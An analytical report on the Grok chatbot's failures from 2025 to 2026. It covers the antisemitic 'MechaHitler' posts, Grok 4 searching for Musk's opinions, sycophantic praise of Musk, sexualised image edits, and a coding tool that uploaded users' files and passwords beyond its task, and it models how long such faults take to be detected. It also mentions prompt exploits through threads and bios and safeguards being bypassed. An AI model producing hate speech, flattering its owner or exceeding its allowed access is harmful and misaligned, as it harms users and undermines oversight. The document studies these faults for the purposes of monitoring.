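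The private version of Grok is a second piece of evidence. Zvi wrote on 9 July that by all reports it had not behaved the same way, and xAI said no other service was affected. If both versions ran on the same weights, as xAI implies, the difference in behavior must come from the instructions, the context, or both. But a question in the private tab has no thread of posts by neo-Nazis above it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the context.

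Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, defended the explanation in an August letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained. She flatly denied that the incident had involved any change to the model's parameters (its weights), training data or fine-tuning. She placed the fault in the bot's "integration layer on X" and called it "a bug, plain and simple". As a lawyer writing to Congress, she had more reason to be careful than whoever runs the Grok account.

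But Lim's denial covers only changes involved in "this incident", which for her began with the code update on 7 July. If xAI had retrained the model before Musk's announcement on 4 July, her denial could still be true. She also described the underlying model as "designed to stick strongly to core beliefs of neutrality" and as sceptical of unverified authority. This closely matches one of the revived instructions, which told Grok to be extremely sceptical and to stick strongly to its core beliefs. Perhaps xAI also trains its models for these traits. If not, Lim was describing the model in words from the instructions she was blaming.

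### The case that the weights mattered

Lim was answering a letter from 20 House members of both parties, which *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) reproduces in full. They asked Musk what exactly xAI had altered before 4 July and whether it had trained Grok on material that promotes Nazi ideology. They also asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". Lim's reply, as far as Jewish Insider quotes it, discusses what changed that week but answers none of these questions, including those about what was in the model beforehand.

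They wrote that Grok "readily generates" such content when somebody removes certain filters, but the main source for the claim that anyone had done so was Grok, which kept attributing its new manner to "Elon's recent tweaks". This is no better as evidence than what Grok had written about its instructions in May. The senators made a similar mistake on 21 July, when they wrote that xAI had blamed the Holocaust reply in May on the unauthorised modification, an explanation that had come from Grok.

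Several experts also doubted that a prompt alone had caused the posts. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a shift in training "would more likely explain this than a system prompt". Zvi was "very confident" that adding the suspect line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and considered fine-tuning the default explanation. Read said in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that a prompt edit does not usually produce a total change of personality.

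But Messing and Zvi were speaking before the apology, about the line on politically incorrect claims. They may well have been right about that line. Informed Comment observed that nothing in the public instructions explicitly directed Grok to produce hate speech. Neither Messing nor Zvi had seen the instruction to copy the tone of a thread, which is a much more likely cause. Their argument weakens the popular explanation of 8 July more than it weakens xAI's. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, whom Czopek interviewed, disagreed with them and said that a single sentence "can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

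Grok's unprompted remarks are a more serious problem for xAI's explanation. If the fault was mirroring, Grok should have needed something to mirror. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes threads in which Grok brought up Cindy Steinberg without prompting. It also gives a weaker example, a thread in which it says Grok used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", unprompted. Grok had already written "Heil Hitler" in that thread and a user had asked for a joke about the Holocaust, so there was plenty to mirror.

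The Steinberg replies are harder to explain by mirroring, but another of the revived instructions might account for them. xAI had told Grok that if any news, backstory or world event was related to a post, "you must mention it". The floods were the news of the week, and the quarrel over Steinberg was the backstory. This instruction was not among the three xAI blamed. Zvi cautions that a user can hide invisible text in a message to Grok, so a screenshot of any apparently unprompted reply doesn't prove that there was no prompt.

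Musk may have meant liberal journalism, not Nazi forums, when he said on 12 July that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, though the remark seems to blame the weights for the posts. Three weeks earlier, annoyed that Grok agreed with mainstream news outlets, he had complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data", in a post that Axios quotes. The statement on the evening of 8 July, which promised to update the model "where training could be improved", also suggests a fault in training, but it came within hours, before xAI had found the cause.

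There is good evidence that the weights could supply such material. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because companies first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, tried to measure how much extremist text is in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens, mostly from widely used sources. They drew 200,000 documents at random, had several language models pick out the extremist ones, and had another model check the picks. Depending on the model and the definition of extremism, between 150 and 286 documents remained after the check, or roughly one in a thousand. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of them closely. She judged ten to be extremist, nine of those right-wing, and another six to be hate speech.

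So the software was right about roughly half of the documents in that small sample. Even so, Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that the whole collection probably contains hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents, and they treat this as a lower bound because they could not check what the software had missed. Dolma is not Grok's training data, which xAI has not disclosed. But Grok's data was probably no cleaner, since it also includes posts from X.

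This explains how a model can write like a Nazi, but it applies to nearly every large model, and most did not produce posts like Grok's. Later training makes a difference. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) describes a stress test that pushed models to produce increasingly toxic text. Several called for the extermination of Jews and denied the Holocaust or blamed the Jews for it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted in the same test, although their makers had presumably also started with web text.

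### Old and new instructions, Grok and another model

The two accounts imply different results for an experiment that runs the 8 July threads through Grok and another company's model, each with and without the revived instructions. Some evidence already exists for most of these four combinations.

| | Without the revived instructions | With the revived instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok** | Antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood in answer to leading questions; no known praise of Hitler that week before the update | Praise of Hitler, "MechaHitler", violent fantasies |
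| **Another model** | Some antisemitic bias in tests; nothing comparable in ordinary use | No published test |

Let *g*₁ be the share of pro-Nazi replies that Grok gives with the instructions and *g*₀ the share without them, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the same shares for the other model. The difference *g*₁ − *g*₀ measures what the instructions did to Grok. Whether Grok's training made it unusually susceptible depends on another quantity:

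(*g*₁ − *g*₀) − (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok gives 30 pro-Nazi replies in 1,000 threads with the instructions and none without them. If the other model also goes from none to about 30, the difference between the two increases is about zero, and the instructions would have corrupted either model. If the other model gives none in both cases, the difference is three percentage points, and something in Grok's weights must explain it. One comparison model would not be enough, because it might be unusually resistant to such instructions.

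xAI has tested the top row. Its engineers ran the ablations, and after deleting the instructions they simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off and confirmed that the problem was gone. But the company published no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the three lines caused the behaviour every time or once in a thousand attempts. It also printed one of the lines in two slightly different wordings, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants to repeat the test exactly.

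The public record before and after the repair is weak evidence of the cause. When @grok came back, trolls called for the return of MechaHitler, and in a reply that Engadget quotes, Grok called it "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". That fits xAI's explanation, but xAI had also rewritten the system around the model and the prompt, and had released Grok 4 in the meantime. If the account returned on the new model, the weights had changed as well.

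The closest thing to an outside replication is a New York Times test of the published prompt, summarised by The Decoder. The Times ran old and new versions of the prompt through Grok's API, which lets programmers supply their own instructions. With the 6 July version, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, the reverse of the answer that had annoyed Musk. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A few sentences in the prompt can thus shift Grok's politics a good deal, but on some subjects the training has a stronger effect. The test was about political opinions, though, and did not include the revived instructions.

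Nobody appears to have published a test of those instructions on a different model. It would not be hard to do, since xAI has published the text and anyone can download many other models. Because the lines were "deprecated", xAI must also have used them before, presumably with an earlier version of Grok. They did not produce similar posts then, or at least none that made the news, so something else must have been different in July. It could have been the model, or the new lines of 6 July, which may have combined badly with the old ones. It could also have been the users, who by Tuesday afternoon were competing to provoke the bot.

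The code update most likely triggered the praise of Hitler. xAI's timing, the apparently normal private version and the echo of "maximally based" all support this explanation, and no rival accounts for them as well. The update cannot explain the Hollywood replies, which must have an earlier cause, perhaps the "politically incorrect" line in the prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that a slightly stricter form of that line was in the revised prompt after the apology.

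Something in the weights made the posts possible. An instruction to match the tone of a thread contains no Nazi vocabulary and no opinion about surnames, so Grok must have learned at least part of that in training. In that limited sense, the lawmakers were right and Lim's answer missed the point. Whether Grok's weights were worse than those of other companies' models is a separate question, and answering it requires the entry missing from the table.

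## July 2025 to November 2026: later Grok failures and what the fixes changed

xAI presented Grok 4 on Wednesday 9 July 2025, the day after it had switched off the @grok account. Within a week, users had caught the new model doing two things that no known instruction told it to do. It looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and its most expensive version gave its surname as "Hitler".

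### Musk's opinions and a surname from a meme

Grok 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, as Grok 3 did with "Think" switched on, and the app lists the searches it makes. Some users asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's recent posts. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard opened the sources and wrote on 10 July that "every message is from Elon", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. Howard had learned of this from other users, so the first report came within about a day of the release.

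Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's views was easy to reproduce. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a blog post of 11 July, says he paid $22.50 for a month's subscription, asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, and saw the behaviour on his first attempt. Grok searched for posts "from:elonmusk" that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, collected 19 posts and ten web pages, and answered "Israel". Journalists got a similar result with "Should we colonize Mars?", according to AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). But Grok did not look up Musk's views on the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

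Grok's statements in May about its own instructions were weak evidence. Its explanations in the trace of why it is searching are weak evidence too, because the model generates them in the same way. The search itself is better evidence, because the software ran it and anyone could open the posts it returned.

Grok did not always search for Musk's posts. One user saw it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long comparison with a table rather than the one-word answer he had requested. Willison also got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. xAI had instead told Grok to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" for controversial questions.

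Willison's best guess was that Grok "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it searched for Musk's view when asked for its own. xAI gave almost the same explanation on 15 July, quoted in Willison (2025). It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

If that is right, the fault was in the model's weights. Nobody had added an instruction, and the behaviour appeared under ordinary ones. It required a search tool, but the model specified whose posts to search for. So users found a fault in the weights about as quickly as they had found the "white genocide" instruction. But it helped that many people were trying a new model at once and that the app showed its searches. Without the search trace, they would have seen only the word "Israel", and nobody could have told that Grok had looked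 up its owner's posts.

The surname fault took a little longer to find. On 13 July Riley Goodside, who is known for experiments with prompts, posted that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, answered "Hitler" when asked to return its surname and no other text. Goodside got the same answer in five separate chats in a row, according to TechIssuesToday, and other subscribers confirmed it. If the chance in each chat had been one half, five in a row would happen only once in 32 attempts, so the model probably gave this answer almost every time. It still took four days after the release for the fault to be reported, perhaps because few people had both paid for this version and asked for its surname.

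xAI explained that Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The company had deleted many of the posts of 8 July, but it could not delete the jokes and news stories about them. Through the search results, *R* in the formula, the incident had reached a product that xAI launched only the day after the posts.

### Repair by prompt

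xAI dealt with both problems by writing new instructions. By 13 July it had added a comment to the prompt, in which the developers wrote that forming opinions from Musk's public statements was "not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". They also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder reported. Two days later came a line telling Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

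To fix the surname problem, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. Someone later added "even when asked", which suggests the first wording was not enough.

Mitigation therefore took about six days from the release, assuming that the new lines worked. That is much longer than the 16 hours xAI counted for the Hitler posts, although xAI used the quickest method it had. There was no faulty line to delete, so xAI could only add a line to suppress the behaviour, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o's flattery. The comment of 13 July is xAI's clearest acknowledgement that it was editing *S* as a substitute for changing *W*.

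### The New York Times test

Other answers that agreed with Musk had a different origin. In early September 2025, the New York Times published a test of xAI's successive prompts, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) mentions thousands of responses. Asking 41 questions once under each of five prompts would give only 205, so the Times must have repeated the questions many times. It needed to do so because answers to the same question can vary by chance.

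The table combines the results from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

| Prompt of | What xAI had changed | Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | The version in use after the "white genocide" replies | Declined to say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
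| 6 July | Allowed "politically incorrect" claims | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Removed that line after the Hitler posts | A clear move to the left; the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | Told Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | A move to the right on most questions; only two genders, the alternative "subjective fluff" |

By 11 July, more than half of the 41 answers had moved to the right, mainly on questions about government and the economy. About a third "had moved to the left", mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). That means at least 21 answers moved right, about 14 moved left, and no more than six did not move. An average over all 41 would have hidden much of this, because the two shifts partly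 cancel.

Instructions meant to make Grok less "woke" moved its answers on abortion to the left, and the reason is unclear. Perhaps a model told to distrust the media and think independently relies instead on what it learned in training, which differs by subject. The Times' results do not establish whether this is what happened, but they show that xAI could not predict the effect of a sentence in the prompt by reading it.

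The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which suggests that the prompts caused the slant. Grok sided with Musk both in its political slant and in its habit of looking up his posts, but the two behaviours seem to have had different causes. xAI could remove the slant by deleting sentences from the prompts, but could not stop the searches that way.

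The test can reconstruct old behaviour only to the extent that the prompt caused it. If xAI also retrained the model between May and July, running the May prompt on a later model would miss the effects of that retraining. The survey questions also had no thread of X posts above them, and the July posts had shown how much a thread can affect Grok's replies.

Users were complaining about individual right-wing answers by the morning of 8 July, when Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on them. If that counts as a report of the misbehaviour, detection took less than two days from the evening of 6 July, when the new lines appeared in the published prompt. But a complaint about one reply could not show how far the answers had moved, on which subjects, or that some had moved in the opposite direction. The Times published those results about eight weeks after the prompt change.

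xAI had published these prompts, so anyone with access to the API could have run the same test in July. In May the effect of a bad instruction had been impossible to miss, because Grok brought up South Africa under pictures of puppies. A modest shift in answers to political questions looks normal one reply at a time, and somebody has to ask the same questions under both prompts to see it.

xAI also did not regard the shift as a fault. Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilisation was at first misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WBUR, 2025). Critics objected to the fix itself. An operator can reverse a prompt quickly only if it wants to, and xAI was getting at least part of what it had asked for.

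### November 2025: Grok praises Musk

xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025. Late on Wednesday the 19th a user asked Grok for an obscene comparison between Musk and the actor Willem Dafoe, and Grok declared Musk the winner while admitting that no data existed. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* had to add an update on Thursday afternoon because so many people had joined in. Grok wrote that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and that it would have picked him ahead of Peyton Manning in the 1998 draft of American football players. It also thought he would make "a better communist than Joseph Stalin".

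Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. This may explain the later examples, since by Thursday people were competing to find the silliest thing Grok would praise him for. It does not explain why Grok named Musk when simply asked who was the greatest person in modern history. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* makes this objection and points out that the praise roughly coincided with the Grok 4.1 update.

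The obvious explanation is the new model, Grok 4.1, and xAI's own figures seem to support it. The model card, which describes how the model was tested, includes scores for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it did not, about three times Grok 4's score of 0.07. The Decoder suspects that xAI's push for emotional intelligence made the model more sycophantic.

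But agreeing with a mistaken user is different from admiring Musk. Someone who asks whether Musk or LeBron James is fitter has not claimed that Musk is, so Grok has no claim to agree with. Putting another name into the same question separates the two, because a model that merely flatters should flatter that person too. When users substituted Bill Gates, Grok often responded "far more critically", according to VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API overshadowed*.

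The comparison also weakens Musk's explanation, because if the wording of the questions had manipulated Grok, the same wording should have worked for Gates. The comparison shows that Grok favored Musk in particular, but not why. Changing the name also changes what Grok finds when it searches, and X probably has more admirers of Musk than of Gates. The praise may have come from the search results, the weights, or both.

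The third possibility is that Grok was instructed to praise Musk. On SpaceXAI's GitHub page, the last change to the published prompts is dated 18 November, one day after the release and one day before the Dafoe question. The timing is consistent with this, but no such instruction has come to light. The line added in July is weak evidence either way, because it was an instruction not to adopt Musk's beliefs and did not cover beliefs about him.

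The evidence does not rule out any of these explanations, but the weights are the most likely source, because Grok 4 had already treated Musk's opinions as its own in July without being told to, and xAI had still not announced the promised fix to the model.

If Grok 4.1's weights were responsible, detection took about two days from the official release, or up to 18 days counting the period from 1 November when xAI was quietly trying the model on part of its live traffic. During that trial, the company had people compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which was which. Such comparisons measure which answer people prefer, and are unlikely to reveal that a model favours a particular billionaire.

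xAI deleted many of the posts and did not answer Engadget's questions about them, beyond an automatic-sounding "Legacy Media Lies". In July it had published the faulty lines and described how its engineers found them. For November there is only Musk's remark.

Later model cards describe fixes made during training. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that honesty training reduces deception and that xAI used it for Grok 4.1. The company measured deception with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model states its real beliefs under pressure to lie. The deception rate still rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.46 without, though the honesty training may have prevented a larger rise.

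xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes a more general method. During training, a language model judges how bad any undesirable behaviour in Grok's output is, and the training process lowers Grok's reward accordingly. xAI applies this penalty both in exercises designed to provoke the behaviour and in ordinary ones. The penalty changes Grok's weights, so its effect does not rely on a line in the prompt that somebody may later delete. However, the method works only if the judge recognises the problem. A judge that sees only an answer praising Musk may take it for an opinion, and would need to see the answer about Gates as well to notice the bias.

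### What became of the May promises

After the "white genocide" replies, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, review every change and monitor Grok around the clock. None of these measures prevented the July incident. The published prompts did not show the revived instructions, and anyone who reviewed the code update missed them.

According to xAI's account, reproduced in Willison (2025), its staff took between one and 13 hours to notice the bad responses. But on 6 July Gizmodo had reported the replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood, and xAI left the bot running and added the "politically incorrect" line to the published prompt that evening. Either the monitoring team missed the Gizmodo story, or nobody thought the replies were serious enough to act on.

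xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the @grok prompt on 8 July. Willison was surprised to find it in Grok 4's own prompt on 11 July, and the Times found it back in the @grok prompt on 15 July. Many people had blamed this line for the Hitler posts, yet no comparable wave of posts followed when xAI restored it. That supports xAI's claim that other instructions were the main cause, although the company had also changed the code and released a new model by then.

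In July, Grok 4 Heavy appeared to break xAI's promise of openness, probably by accident. When a user asked for its system prompt, it replied "Unable to show system prompt", and when asked whether it had instructions to keep the prompt secret, it answered "Yes". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, first treated this as a retreat from xAI's policy, then added that the app might be failing to display text with certain formatting marks. Another user got the prompt by asking for those marks in a different form. Grok's "Yes" was no more reliable as evidence than its confessions in May. Musk made a similar point in August 2025, after X had briefly suspended the @grok account and Grok had given users a political reason: "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

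Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Instead, xAI stopped updating it in November 2025, although SpaceXAI was still updating other projects on GitHub in September 2026. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published its chatbots' system prompts. A year earlier, xAI had been publishing its prompts too.

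### Incidents in 2026

The most harmful episode began in December 2025, when users reported that Grok would alter photos of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. The problem was discovered quickly because Grok did this in public replies, but X was slow to restrict the feature. Users had already got around the safeguards against fake nudes when xAI released its image generator in July 2025, yet X tightened the rules only in January 2026, in steps. By the middle of that month, several jurisdictions had blocked access to Grok or opened criminal investigations. The company could have switched off image editing at any time, as it had switched off text replies in July 2025.

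In March 2026 Grok again posted racist replies on X. In July 2025, people could compare such replies with the published prompt, which gave them something to test even though it was misleading. This time the published prompt was about four months old and predated the current model, so outsiders had little chance of telling whether an instruction or the training caused the replies.

An exploit in August 2026 involved user bios, the short descriptions that people write on their X profiles. If the integration code passes a bio to the model, the user can influence a reply by editing the bio, much as people can by posting in a thread. The company can close such a route by changing the code, without retraining the model.

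One fault that was quick to repair may have been slow to find. Grok Build, a tool that writes software on a user's computer, came out in May 2026. On 14 July the researcher Tinh Dang reported that it was uploading users' entire code collections to the company's storage, including files that users had told it not to open and passwords for other services. Dang calculated that it sent 27,800 times as much data as its task required. The company stopped the uploads the same day by changing a setting on its servers. If the tool had done this since its launch, nobody had publicly reported it for two months. The fault was in ordinary software, which is easy to repair, but the uploads did not appear in anything Grok wrote.

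The US government adopted Grok despite these failures. The General Services Administration, which buys software for US agencies, dropped a planned deal after the Hitler posts, but later agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the same month as the posts. On 12 January 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would put Grok on its networks, including classified ones. Court filings in June showed that the Pentagon had used a government version of Grok in its Maven targeting system during the war with Iran.

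A government version of Grok can have its own system prompt and need not read threads on X, so the instructions behind the May and July 2025 posts would not affect it. Any fault that training had put into the weights would still be present, and far fewer people would be able to notice and report it.

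## How the time to discovery depends on frequency, visibility and volume

Users reported the "white genocide" replies after about seven hours, as far as is known. The New York Times took about eight weeks to publish its measurements of the slant in Grok's political answers. A simple model explains much of the difference. Let *r* be the number of replies Grok posts per hour, *p* the share that show the fault, and *q* the chance that somebody recognises a given faulty reply and reports it publicly.

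In an average hour Grok then posts *rp* faulty replies, and *rpq* of them lead to a report. If the reports are independent of one another, the expected wait for the first one is

*T* = 1 / (*rpq*) hours

Counting replies instead of hours gives the same answer. Each reply has a chance *pq* of leading to a report, so it takes 1/(*pq*) replies on average to get the first report, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. At *r* replies an hour, that many replies take 1/(*rpq*) hours.

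*Asking Grok* gives a lower bound for *r* of about 227 replies an hour. It draws on 452,045 replies that the account posted over the 83 days from 7 March to 28 May 2025, and the true rate may be higher because these are only a sample. Mei and colleagues measured a median of 14,000 an hour that autumn, about 60 times as many. Nobody has measured *p* or *q*, so the values in the table are illustrative.

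| Replies an hour (*r*) | Share faulty (*p*) | Chance of a report (*q*) | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 4.4 hours |
| 227 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 50 years |
| 14,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10 months |
| 227,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 18 days |
| Any number | Any share | 0 | Forever |

A thousandfold rise in volume cuts a 50-year wait to 18 days, but more volume doesn't help if nobody can recognise the fault. These waits are averages, and actual waits vary a lot. The chance that no report has arrived after *t* hours is e^(−*rpqt*). In the first row, half of first reports would come within about three hours, but one in twenty would take more than 13.

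The average number of faulty replies sent before discovery depends only on *q*. It takes an average of 1/*q* faulty replies to produce a report, so if *q* is 1 in 100, the first report comes after about 100 faulty replies, whether those take four hours or 50 years. Higher volume brings the report sooner, but just as many people receive a faulty reply before it comes.

The formula can also be used to estimate *q* from the observed wait. If a tenth of Grok's replies on 14 May were faulty and it was posting 14,000 replies an hour, a seven-hour wait implies that about one faulty reply in 10,000 led to a report. At 227 replies an hour, the estimate is about one in 160. Even if *r* and *p* were known exactly, one incident could not determine *q*, because a seven-hour wait would be unremarkable for any average wait between two hours and twelve days.

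### Two collections of Grok replies

The share of faulty replies on 14 May, *p*, could be estimated from the sample in *Asking Grok*, which covers that day. If the sample is spread evenly over the study's period, it includes about 5,400 replies from 14 May, enough to show roughly when the fault started and stopped. But the study gives no daily figures and does not mention the incident. Its analysis uses only 169,137 of the replies, partly because the researchers dropped every exchange whose question or answer they could no longer retrieve. X deleted many of Grok's replies about South Africa, so a count of those that remain would understate *p*. The July incident came after the study's period.

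Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, gathered a second collection of 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025, a period that includes both dates. They name neither incident. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. It put none under "identity attack", the category for abuse aimed at groups such as Jews, even though Grok had praised Hitler during that period.

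Deletion is one likely reason. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before the team could collect them, and they treat their toxicity rate as a lower bound. But they might have found very little even if X had deleted nothing. In July they were collecting only about 150 threads every six hours, half their usual rate. That is an average of 25 threads an hour, with perhaps 55 Grok replies. At 14,000 replies an hour, a sample of 55 would probably have missed even the trope that Grok reportedly repeated more than 100 times in an hour.

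The method also partly explains the zero. When a reply's overall score was high enough, the software checked the specific categories in a fixed order, with "identity attack" last, and assigned the first that fitted. An antisemitic reply that was also obscene would therefore count only as obscene. The screening would probably have missed the replies of 14 May altogether, because most of them were polite.

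The missing posts may be more informative than the surviving ones. Migliarini and colleagues recorded how many posts were missing from each thread, so anyone with the data can check whether unusually many are missing from 14 May and 8 July. Some loss is normal. When Mei and colleagues looked for Grok's replies again after 48 hours, they could not retrieve 15% of them, and in most of the cases they checked, the user's question was gone too. The check would also miss some deletions, because Migliarini and colleagues included a thread only if they found a surviving Grok reply in it. If X deleted a thread's only Grok reply, the count of missing posts does not include that thread.

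### Why some faults surfaced within hours

Public replies helped people discover the problem because they all appear together on the account's own page, which is where Aric Toler was reading on 14 May. Individual replies often have few readers, and half of those that Mei and colleagues followed had 20 or fewer views after two days. Someone who receives just one reply that brings up South Africa may assume it is a glitch, but someone who reads 50 replies in a row will notice if five of them mention it.

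Most users have little to compare a reply with. In the sample used in *Asking Grok*, 76.8% of users called on the bot only once. The true share is probably lower, because the sample misses most of each person's questions, but many users would still not know how Grok normally answers.

The faults in May and July were easy to recognise because the replies were plainly irrelevant or offensive. The political slant affected many answers to political questions, so *p* was high for those questions, but the slant was hard to recognise in any single answer. When *q* is close to zero, a common fault can take longer to find than a rare one that is easy to recognise.

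The references to South Africa also started suddenly, which made them easier to notice. Regular users could remember how Grok had replied the day before, and many saw the change at about the same time. If the references had become slightly more common each week, people would have had time to get used to them.

Grok's statements about its own instructions probably raised *q* further. People have a much better reason to post a screenshot of a reply that mentions hidden instructions than of one that is merely off topic, whether or not the reply is reliable evidence. The statements also drew attention to the prompt, as Grok's displayed chain of thought had done in February.

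*p* can be written as *sc*, where *s* is the share of conversations that contain the fault's trigger and *c* is the share of those in which the reply is faulty. On 14 May almost any question could trigger the fault, so *s* was close to one. When Grok 4 Heavy gave its surname as "Hitler", *c* was close to one but *s* and *r* were tiny, which would explain why a fault that anyone could recognise took four days to find.

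### Where the formula fails

The formula treats every faulty reply as a separate chance of discovery. In July, however, many faulty replies appeared in the same threads, where the same people read them. Suppose faulty replies come in batches of 50, and the readers of each batch either report it or enjoy it as a group. There are then a fiftieth as many independent chances of discovery, and the expected wait is 50 times longer. Most readers of Grok's "Hitler" reply under Andrew Torba's post would probably have enjoyed it.

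After a prominent report, journalists start testing the bot, which raises *q*, and trolls try to provoke similar responses, which raises *p*. The number of complaints by the end of the day is therefore a poor guide to how common the fault was before the report.

An average value of *q* can also mislead. If users reported half of all kinds of fault at a rate of 2 in 100 and never recognised the other half, the average would be 1 in 100, which gives a wait of 4.4 hours in the first row of the table. But users would find half of the faults after 2.2 hours on average and would never find the rest.

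Private use lowers *q* even for an obvious fault. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the @grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days around New Year 2026. Because the images were public, the Center for Countering Digital Hate could examine a random sample of 20,000, and it found that about 65% were sexualised. X then restricted the account, but the app and website went on producing such images in private. Nobody outside the company can randomly sample those images, and the people who asked for them have no reason to complain.

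Volume alone is therefore a poor guide to discovery. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply to each will produce one such reply a day on average. This is *rp*, the rate of harmful replies. The public hears of them at the lower rate *rpq*, where *q* is the chance that a harmful reply becomes public. For private chats, *q* may be far below 1 in 100.

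If ordinary users never supply a fault's trigger, *s* is zero and the expected wait is infinite, however shocking the reply would be. Anyone who knows the trigger can still produce the fault at will.

Random sampling, as in the study of Grok's images, can find common faults without waiting for complaints, but it usually misses rare ones. A sample of 20,000 has about a 2% chance of containing an example of a one-in-a-million fault. Two other methods extract more information from a small number of replies.

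### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A model can give different replies to the same question, so one acceptable reply does not show that the next will be acceptable. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a fraudulent email, to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most probable reply to each. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74% of the requests.

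Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures before they happen. They estimate each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is negligible for most questions, and much of the risk comes from the few where it is highest. They measure how fast the highest probability rises as the number of questions grows, and assume that it will keep rising in the same way.

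Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Using ten times as many questions has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 questions and −1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which are probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. Developers could then use a test of 1,000 questions, the worst of which failed once in 10,000 attempts, to predict that the worst of 100,000 would fail about once in 60.

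They convert each elicitation probability *h* into a score, −log(−log *h*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of questions. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

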